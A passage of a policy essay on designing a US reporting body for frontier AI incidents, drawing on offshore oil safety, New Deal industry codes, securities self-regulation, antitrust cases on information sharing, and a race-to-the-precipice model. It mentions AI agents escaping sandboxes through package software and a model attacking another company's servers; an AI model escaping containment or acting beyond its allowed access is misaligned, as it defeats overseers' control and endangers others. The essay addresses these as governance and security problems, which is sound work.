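At least six of the nine missing deaths happened at facilities run by non-members, four of them in a helicopter crash on a platform, but the 2024 death happened during work for a member. Deaths are the easiest incidents to check, so the Center's figures for less serious incidents could be less accurate. The blog still credits the Center with improving members' safety management and spreading good practice.

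The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), a much larger review, reached a similar conclusion. Offshore work had become safer since 2010, but the review found "little evidence" that companies were working together on safety culture, Safety+Health reported. According to Oilwoman Magazine's *Measurement and management of systemic risk in Gulf of Mexico*, the review found the Center an effective place for companies to do this, but not all of them took part.

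The government has also run its own confidential reporting scheme, SafeOCS, which covers equipment failures that companies must report under federal rules. Participation rose from 3 to 59 per cent, according to BSEE (2018), then the offshore safety regulator. The regulator's yearly tables used to mix data submitted by operators with its own records of incidents and inspections, which could confuse readers about where the figures came from. MMA's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026), from the agency that has since absorbed BSEE, separates the two kinds of data. An AI reporting body could avoid this confusion by labelling each figure from the start as a developer's claim or an outsider's finding.

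Oil companies were harder to organise than nuclear utilities. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* cites a fragmented industry, equipment that moves from place to place, antitrust concerns and trade secrets. AI developers also have antitrust concerns and trade secrets, but their industry is not fragmented.

The government could have closed the gaps in the Center's membership. It controls access to the oil and gas under federal waters, and the commission pointed out that the government could require companies to participate in a safety institute as a condition of drilling there. AI developers don't need the government's permission to train a model, so Congress would have to create a separate requirement for them to participate in a safety body.

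### Industry codes with the force of law

The National Industrial Recovery Act, which Congress passed in June 1933, gave industry groups far more power than either the chemical or the oil programme had. Trade associations drafted "codes of fair competition" that covered wages, hours and often minimum prices in their industries. Once President Franklin Roosevelt approved a code, it bound every company in the industry, including those that had opposed it. Companies that followed it were exempt from antitrust law, and those that broke it faced fines of up to $500 a day. If an industry didn't produce an acceptable code, the president could impose one.

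The National Recovery Administration (NRA), which ran the system, put more than 500 codes in place in under two years, faster than any ordinary regulator could have written them. But its officials often knew less about an industry than the businessmen they negotiated with, and in many industries the trade association also supplied most of the people who administered the code.

Companies soon diverged. A minimum price helps every seller as long as the others respect it, but each can win customers by charging slightly less. The same temptation keeps firms silent in the five-firm reporting game. In the lumber industry, so many mills undercut the code that its minimum prices had collapsed by the end of 1934. The NRA had too few staff to pursue most violators, and companies that had complied saw their rivals go unpunished.

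Enforcement could also be harsh on people with little influence over the rules. In 1934 a New Jersey court jailed Jacob Maged, a tailor, for pressing a suit for 35 cents when the code price was 40. A small shop might attract customers only through lower prices, so a minimum price could do more harm to it than to a large competitor. Roosevelt appointed a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow to investigate such complaints. It reported in May 1934 that large companies dominated many of the codes and used them against small ones. The head of the NRA rejected its conclusions. The board had worked in haste and heard mainly from people with grievances, so its report is better evidence of how small firms felt than of how often the codes harmed them.

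The Supreme Court unanimously ended the system on 27 May 1935 in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, a case about a Brooklyn poultry business. The Court held that Congress had not said clearly enough what a code should achieve, which left the president with almost unlimited discretion to turn an industry's proposals into law. It also held that the federal government couldn't regulate the wages and hours of a business that sold its chickens locally. The Court has since taken a much broader view of federal power over commerce, so this second objection would be unlikely to apply to a law on frontier AI.

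The first objection is more relevant, because the president approved every NRA code and the Court still found that insufficient. A law that required an AI body to write "appropriate safety rules" and a department to approve them would be more vulnerable to this objection than one that named the dangers, specified who must report and limited what the rules could cover. Thomas's plan would limit the supervisor's changes to subjects listed in the statute.

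In most other respects, the NRA had little in common with an AI reporting body. It covered hundreds of industries and tried to raise prices during a depression, whereas the AI body would have a few members and no reason to discuss prices. Small firms' complaints about the NRA are more relevant, and the head of Cohere has already made a similar complaint about the dominant American laboratories.

### How the SEC's control over Wall Street grew

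Securities self-regulation survived the 1930s because the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let the stock exchanges keep regulating themselves, with the SEC able to step in if they failed. In 1938 the Maloney Act extended this arrangement to dealers who traded outside the exchanges, and their association later became part of FINRA.

Over the next decades, the exchanges protected their members as well as the public. For generations, stockbrokers had charged fixed minimum commissions, which spared them from competing on price. The SEC abolished these in May 1975. A month later, Congress rewrote the law to tighten the SEC's control over the private bodies and give it more power to write its own rules and enforce the law directly. According to the Cato Institute, the SEC also influenced the private bodies through informal pressure. The institute calls the whole process the federalisation of self-regulation,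 but accepts that some of it was justified because a private body that can expel a firm holds considerable public power.

The SEC also loosened its control in 2004, when it began a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The National Commission recounts that Bear Stearns and others failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices, and that the SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The SEC's growing control over private regulators was therefore a response to particular failures, and officials were still willing to trust the industry when markets were calm.

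### Why the government must have the last word

American courts have another reason to insist on public control. A company's competitors may gain from rules that harm it, and the company can't vote them out of office. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. In 1940 it upheld a revised system in which coal producers proposed minimum prices but a government commission decided on them. The core of the private nondelegation doctrine, as the law firm Sidley (2024) explains, is that an accountable agency must keep the final authority to approve, reject or change what the private body does.

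The doctrine was the basis of the Alpine ruling against FINRA. On 22 November 2024 the appeals court ordered FINRA not to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, through its fast-track process until the firm had obtained a full SEC review or the deadline for seeking one had passed, according to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC could rule in its favour.

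The preliminary ruling concerned only expulsion before government review. According to Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated other penalties differently because the SEC can reverse them afterwards. The court didn't decide Alpine's separate argument about how FINRA's officials are appointed. FINRA can still examine firms and impose lesser penalties while the SEC's review is pending.

Even so, the doctrine takes away some of the speed expected of self-regulation, because a private body's strongest decisions have to wait until an agency has examined them. Thomas warns that some courts have suggested the supervisor must be able to edit rules as well as veto them, a power that a political appointee could use to take over the drafting. Thomas would require the supervisor to give reasons, hold a public consultation when it requests a rule, and defend disputed changes in court. These protections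 are sensible, but each would add to the delay.

In 2020, Congress created a private national authority for horse racing, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission. An appeals court ruled in 2022 that the commission had too little power over the authority's rules, and Congress strengthened that power within weeks. Developers that disliked an AI body's rules could bring a similar challenge, and the body might spend its first years in court.

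Government supervision would slow some of a reporting body's actions but not others. If the body learned that models could escape through a flaw in widely used sandbox software, it could warn every developer the same day, because a warning isn't binding. It could also publish guidance on how to fill in a form. But it would need the supervisor's approval to add near misses to the list of events that developers must report. And if membership were a legal condition of releasing models, it probably couldn't expel a developer for hiding an escape until the government had reviewed the case. Congress could limit the delay by setting deadlines for these reviews.

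### The trouble with famous cases

These four cases and the three successes (INPO, the electricity body and the New York banks) are not a sound basis for estimating how often self-regulation works. People remember INPO because of Three Mile Island, and lawyers remember the NRA because the Supreme Court struck it down. Bodies that quietly did their job, or that companies quietly abandoned, are much less likely to be included. Barnett and King cite a review that found only one management study comparing conditions before and after such a body existed. That study looked at hotel owners at Niagara Falls, who agreed to limit development near the water and so protected the view that attracted their guests.

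Famous cases can also mislead about causes. Barnett and King criticise researchers who identify a problem that a body might have solved and then assume that it did. King and Lenox stress that Responsible Care is a single case, even with data from thousands of plants.

The count also depends on choices that have no right answer. Responsible Care looks like a failure when judged by pollution but possibly a success when judged by accidents. The NRA could count as one failure or, if each code is counted separately, as more than 500, though some of the codes may have worked tolerably until the Court ended them all on the same day.

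## What rivals may lawfully share, and what is unsafe to share

Unlike companies that followed a New Deal code, AI developers have no exemption from antitrust law, so they have to comply with it when they exchange safety reports. They also have to keep the reports away from people who could use them to attack or steal a model.

### Two cases about timber

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to combine in restraint of trade. The obvious example is an agreement to raise prices, but companies can get a similar result without an agreement if they know enough about each other. Suppose five mills sell the same timber. A mill that cuts its output alone loses customers. If all five can see each other's orders and production plans, each can cut back, check within days that the others have done the same, and wait for the price to rise. Established companies can also use cooperation to exclude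 a newcomer, for example by writing a technical standard that only their own products meet.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Column & Lumber Company et al. v. United States* (1921) concerned a scheme for sharing sales data among hardwood producers. Its 365 members ran about 5 per cent of the country's hardwood mills but produced a third of the hardwood. They reported every sale daily, with the buyer's name and an exact copy of the order, and a "manager of statistics" sent the details to all members. The scheme officially covered only past sales, but members also estimated their next two months' production in questionnaires and discussed the market at 49 meetings in about a year. At one meeting the chairman warned that "no man is safe in increasing his production".

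The members had never formally agreed on prices or output, and they blamed high prices on rain and low post-war stocks. Their lawyers also pointed out that the sales reports, with the manager's market comments attached, went to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Court still found an illegal conspiracy. Sending the government a copy didn't make the exchange lawful, and AI developers should not expect it to protect them either.

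Four years later, a group of flooring manufacturers won *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Assn. et al. v. United States* (1925) at the U.S. Supreme Court, although they controlled a larger share of their market.

| | American Column | Maple Flooring |
|---|---|---|
| Share of national output | One-third | About 70 per cent |
| What members learned | Past sales, plus forecasts of output and demand | Completed sales, costs, stocks and orders |
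| Names | Buyers named | No buyers named; mills not identified after July 1923 |
| Who else could read it | Some government offices and publications | Anyone, through trade journals |
| Meetings | Speakers urged lower output | No talk of prices after June 1923 |
| Ruling | Illegal | Legal |

The Court held that gathering and spreading information was not in itself a restraint of trade. The restraint begins when competitors use the information to act together.

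An exchange of AI incident reports would more closely resemble the flooring case if it described past events, left out customers and plans, and led to no joint decision about products. Publishing everything, as the flooring manufacturers did, would be dangerous for safety reports. The small number of developers also makes an exchange harder to defend. In *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), the Court condemned an exchange of prices among sellers who dominated a regional market, even though they hadn't agreed to stick to those prices. Incident reports differ from that exchange because a description of a faulty sandbox doesn't help rivals decide what to charge.

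### Warnings about flaws, and agreements to slow down

The closest official guidance is a joint statement on sharing information about cyberattacks, issued in April 2014 by the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce antitrust law. Bill Baer, who then ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, called properly designed sharing "an antitrust no-brainer". According to Mondaq, the agencies were unlikely to object if companies shared technical information such as the signatures of known threats and ways to defend against them, but this did not apply to information about prices, output, customers or strategic plans.

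According to the Department of Justice, the antitrust agencies consider whether an exchange of information makes companies more able or more willing to raise prices or to reduce output, quality, service or innovation. A company that is unsure about a plan can describe it to the department in advance and ask whether the department would sue, a procedure called a business review. In 2014 the department used this procedure to clear TruSTAR, a platform on which members share data about cyber incidents and work out remedies. A portal on which AI developers warned each other about sandbox flaws would be very similar.

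An agreement to slow AI development is much harder to defend legally. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asks AI companies to hold back new capabilities until safety research catches up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that such commitments among laboratories could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections, including the one for joint research, are only partial. Amodei himself wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

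Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Giving his personal opinion, he said he fears the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate. Two Biden administration officials were also unconvinced, Mondaq reports. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws already cover dangerous products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, said companies don't need an exemption for legitimate safety work because antitrust law doesn't forbid it.

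Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, was more encouraging. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern, though he said none had asked for a meeting. He also said the administration was considering updating the 2014 guidance to cover AI threats.

These people were partly answering different questions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown, far more than Amodei's phrase suggests. Even some of the companies see no obstacle to conversations about safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said in September that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk to them.

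Outside experts mostly agree with Kanter. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust specialists whether developers should get special protection if they agree to slow down. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One doubted that courts may weigh safety against competition at all, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). In that case, engineers had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap work would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Developers that agreed to delay their models could expect a similar ruling if safety were their only defence.

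A single message can contain both kinds of information. Suppose a developer writes to its rivals, "Our model escaped through this flaw, we have closed it, and we are postponing our launch until March." The rivals need the first part to check their own systems. From the last part, they learn that they can postpone their launches too without losing customers, and a court might treat it as evidence of an understanding between them. A common form should therefore have no field for release dates or training plans, and the body's staff should delete such details before passing a report on.

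Each company can still lawfully decide on its own to slow down, and announce that decision. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on the next Astra model, according to Holland & Knight. If OpenAI had first agreed with Anthropic and Google that all three would pause, it would have needed legal advice, because that agreement could have violated antitrust law.

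Some cooperation protects both security and profits, which makes it harder to judge. In April OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wouldn't comment on that project but said his team monitored such matters, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

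### How much guidance would settle

Only Congress can create an exemption. Guidance just describes how the federal agencies intend to use their own powers, so a state attorney general or a competitor could still sue. A judge might find the guidance persuasive but wouldn't have to follow it.

The general rules are also unsettled. In 2000, the agencies issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements they would normally leave alone. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* recounts that the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies were still working on new ones in July. The planned Standards Authority would be wise to request a business review before it collects its first report.

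A company may not want to make that request, because getting advice would mean describing its failures to one part of the government while another part is investigating it. Ferguson has opened an FTC investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

A legal duty to report avoids much of this risk. A developer that sends a report to an agency because a statute requires it has not agreed on anything with its rivals, and the agency can then decide what to tell them. This is an advantage of the FRONTIER Act over a body that the developers set up themselves. Le360 (2026) reports that even a purely private AI watchdog would need a law to avoid accusations of collusion. That seems too strong for technical warnings, since TruSTAR operated without one, but it is more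 plausible for a body that decides when its members may release a model.

### Developers outside the group

Smaller companies worry about the same power over releases. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to having the rules written by "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Le360 reports that David Sacks, an influential adviser to President Trump, also warned of an AI cartel and said any company that wanted to slow down should do so alone. Few companies will do that, given how much money investors have put into the race.

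Shared safety tests are the most likely way to shut out a competitor. AI Central points out that a company that helps set the threshold for a dangerous capability also influences whether and when a rival's model clears it. Even a threshold set in good faith can suit the people who wrote it, because they will naturally choose tests they already know how to run.

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and once it is on other people's computers, its developer can't watch what it does or switch it off. OpenAI could routinely follow a rule that every developer must monitor its agents, but an open-weight developer couldn't follow it after release. Such a rule would amount to a decision about whether open-weight models should exist, even if some people would say it fairly reflects their danger. Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't make that decision, because they sell access to closed models.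 FedScoop reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants more American open-source models to compete with China's and warned Congress that "regulatory capture" by the large laboratories would stop innovation.

Limiting the benefits of a group to its members can also raise antitrust questions. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic organised to find security holes in critical infrastructure, gives its members exclusive use of a powerful model, Mythos Preview. In April an article in ProMarket argued that this could breach the Sherman Act. A body that shares incident reports only with companies that contribute them would raise a milder form of the same question. A small developer with no incidents to report could be left using a sandbox that all its larger rivals know is broken.

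The body could let any developer join on the same terms and count a truthful "nothing to report" as a contribution. Urgent warnings should go to everyone who runs the affected software, including non-members. That would sometimes help a Chinese laboratory, but nobody would be safer if its agents could escape through a known vulnerability.

### What an attacker could learn

An incident report can help an attacker. It may describe a working method, such as how OpenAI's agents got out through the package software. It may show which alarms a company had switched off or how long its staff took to react. It may also reveal how capable an unreleased model is, which interests foreign governments as much as competitors.

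A reporting body would gather this information in one place, so a spy would no longer have to break into every American laboratory to get it. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, warn of this risk but also warn against overreacting to it. If security agencies took charge, the body could become an arm of the intelligence services without their usual safeguards. If it avoided secret material altogether, the United States might first learn of a dangerous capability from an adversary.

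One proposal would publish ratings, give confidential findings to the developer concerned, and classify the details of dangerous capabilities. It would define these three levels of disclosure before the first secret finding arrives, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

A small security-cleared group inside the intelligence services would also tell evaluators what it knows about real threats so that they could design better tests, but the government would not write the tests.

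For incident reports, a fourth level would carry technical warnings to rivals, who can't repair anything with a public rating.

Gekker and colleagues, in their July 2026 agenda for AI security, describe a similar arrangement, in which laboratories, other industries and government would share threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons through dedicated, trusted systems. They also want the government to give laboratories classified intelligence about who is trying to steal from them, which would give companies a reason to take part. The experts who considered such sharing important ranked it only sixth for cost-effectiveness. They ranked playbooks for responding to incidents third, so a new body might start with those.

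Several people who wrote the agenda work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories. They disclose that some of the agenda's recommendations could bring Irregular business, and they name audits and test specifications among these. They don't name information sharing, so there is less reason to distrust its ranking.

A reporting body can also make itself a less attractive target by storing less information. The developer could keep the full logs on its own premises, where the body's investigators would read them, much as federal inspectors read INPO's reports on nuclear plants without keeping copies. The body would store a short report and a digital fingerprint of the logs, which would reveal any later tampering. This would be slower than holding the logs itself, and it would require a firm legal duty on the developer to preserve them. Details of a software flaw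 become less dangerous once the software's maker has fixed it, so the body could warn affected companies immediately and the public after the fix.

### When knowing about a rival makes a race more dangerous

Some information might be better left unshared, even with no spies. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model in which teams compete to create the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that the world avoids a disaster. The teams may also be hostile to one another, and at full hostility a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

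Two fully hostile teams could each have any capability from 0 to 1. In this example, the stronger has 0.8 and the weaker 0.7. If both know these numbers, the weaker team has nothing to lose by abandoning safety, which gives it a speed of 0.7. The stronger team must then keep its safety level just under 0.1 to stay ahead, so the chance of disaster is about 90 per cent. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that number. The stronger team chooses 0.4 and still wins, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Teams that don't even know their own capability both choose 0.5.

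| What each team knows | Chance of disaster if the weaker team has 0.7 | If the weaker team has 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 50% |
| Only its own | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 90% | 40% |

Knowing a rival's capability is therefore very dangerous in a close race and helpful in a lopsided one, where the leader can see that it has time to be careful. Averaged over every possible pair of fully hostile teams, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent whether teams know both capabilities or only their own. Real developers already know their own, so the model suggests that learning about each other would add little risk on average, though it would add risk in a close race.

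The result depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which safety always slows a team down and only the winner's precautions matter. It also assumes that teams can't make agreements or learn from one another how to be safe with less effort. Because the model rules out such learning, it is less informative about reports of failures. A warning about a security hole in a popular sandbox lets a rival become safer with a few hours' work, and it needn't reveal who is ahead.

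Some failure reports reveal how capable a developer's models are, such as a report that a research model discovered an unknown software flaw and attacked another company's servers. A rival that had thought itself safely ahead might respond by cutting its own testing. The body should therefore remove evidence of capability from what it sends to competitors, as well as the trade secrets and names that an anonymised report would already omit.

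### Who could see each part of a report

The table applies these considerations to a single incident report. If a neutral body received the reports, as NASA does for aviation, its staff would have the access listed under "Regulator". "Outside researchers" means investigators whom the body has vetted and who have signed confidentiality agreements.

| Part of the report | Regulator | Rivals | Outside researchers | Public |
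|---|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of incident it was and what harm it did | At once | At once, in general terms | In full | In a regular summary |
| The developer's name | At once | Only if already public | Yes | If outsiders were harmed |
| A flaw in widely used software, and how to close it | At once | At once, if they use the software | At once, if they can help to fix it | After the repair |
| Working steps for an attack | Cleared staff only | Only what they need to test their own repair | On secure premises | No |
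| Why monitoring failed and how staff responded | In full | The general lesson | In full | The general lesson |
| An unreleased model's capabilities and design | What the investigation needs, read at the developer's premises | No | The same as the regulator | Only what the developer announces |
| Release dates and training plans | Only if the danger is imminent, and outside the common form | No | No | Only what the developer announces |
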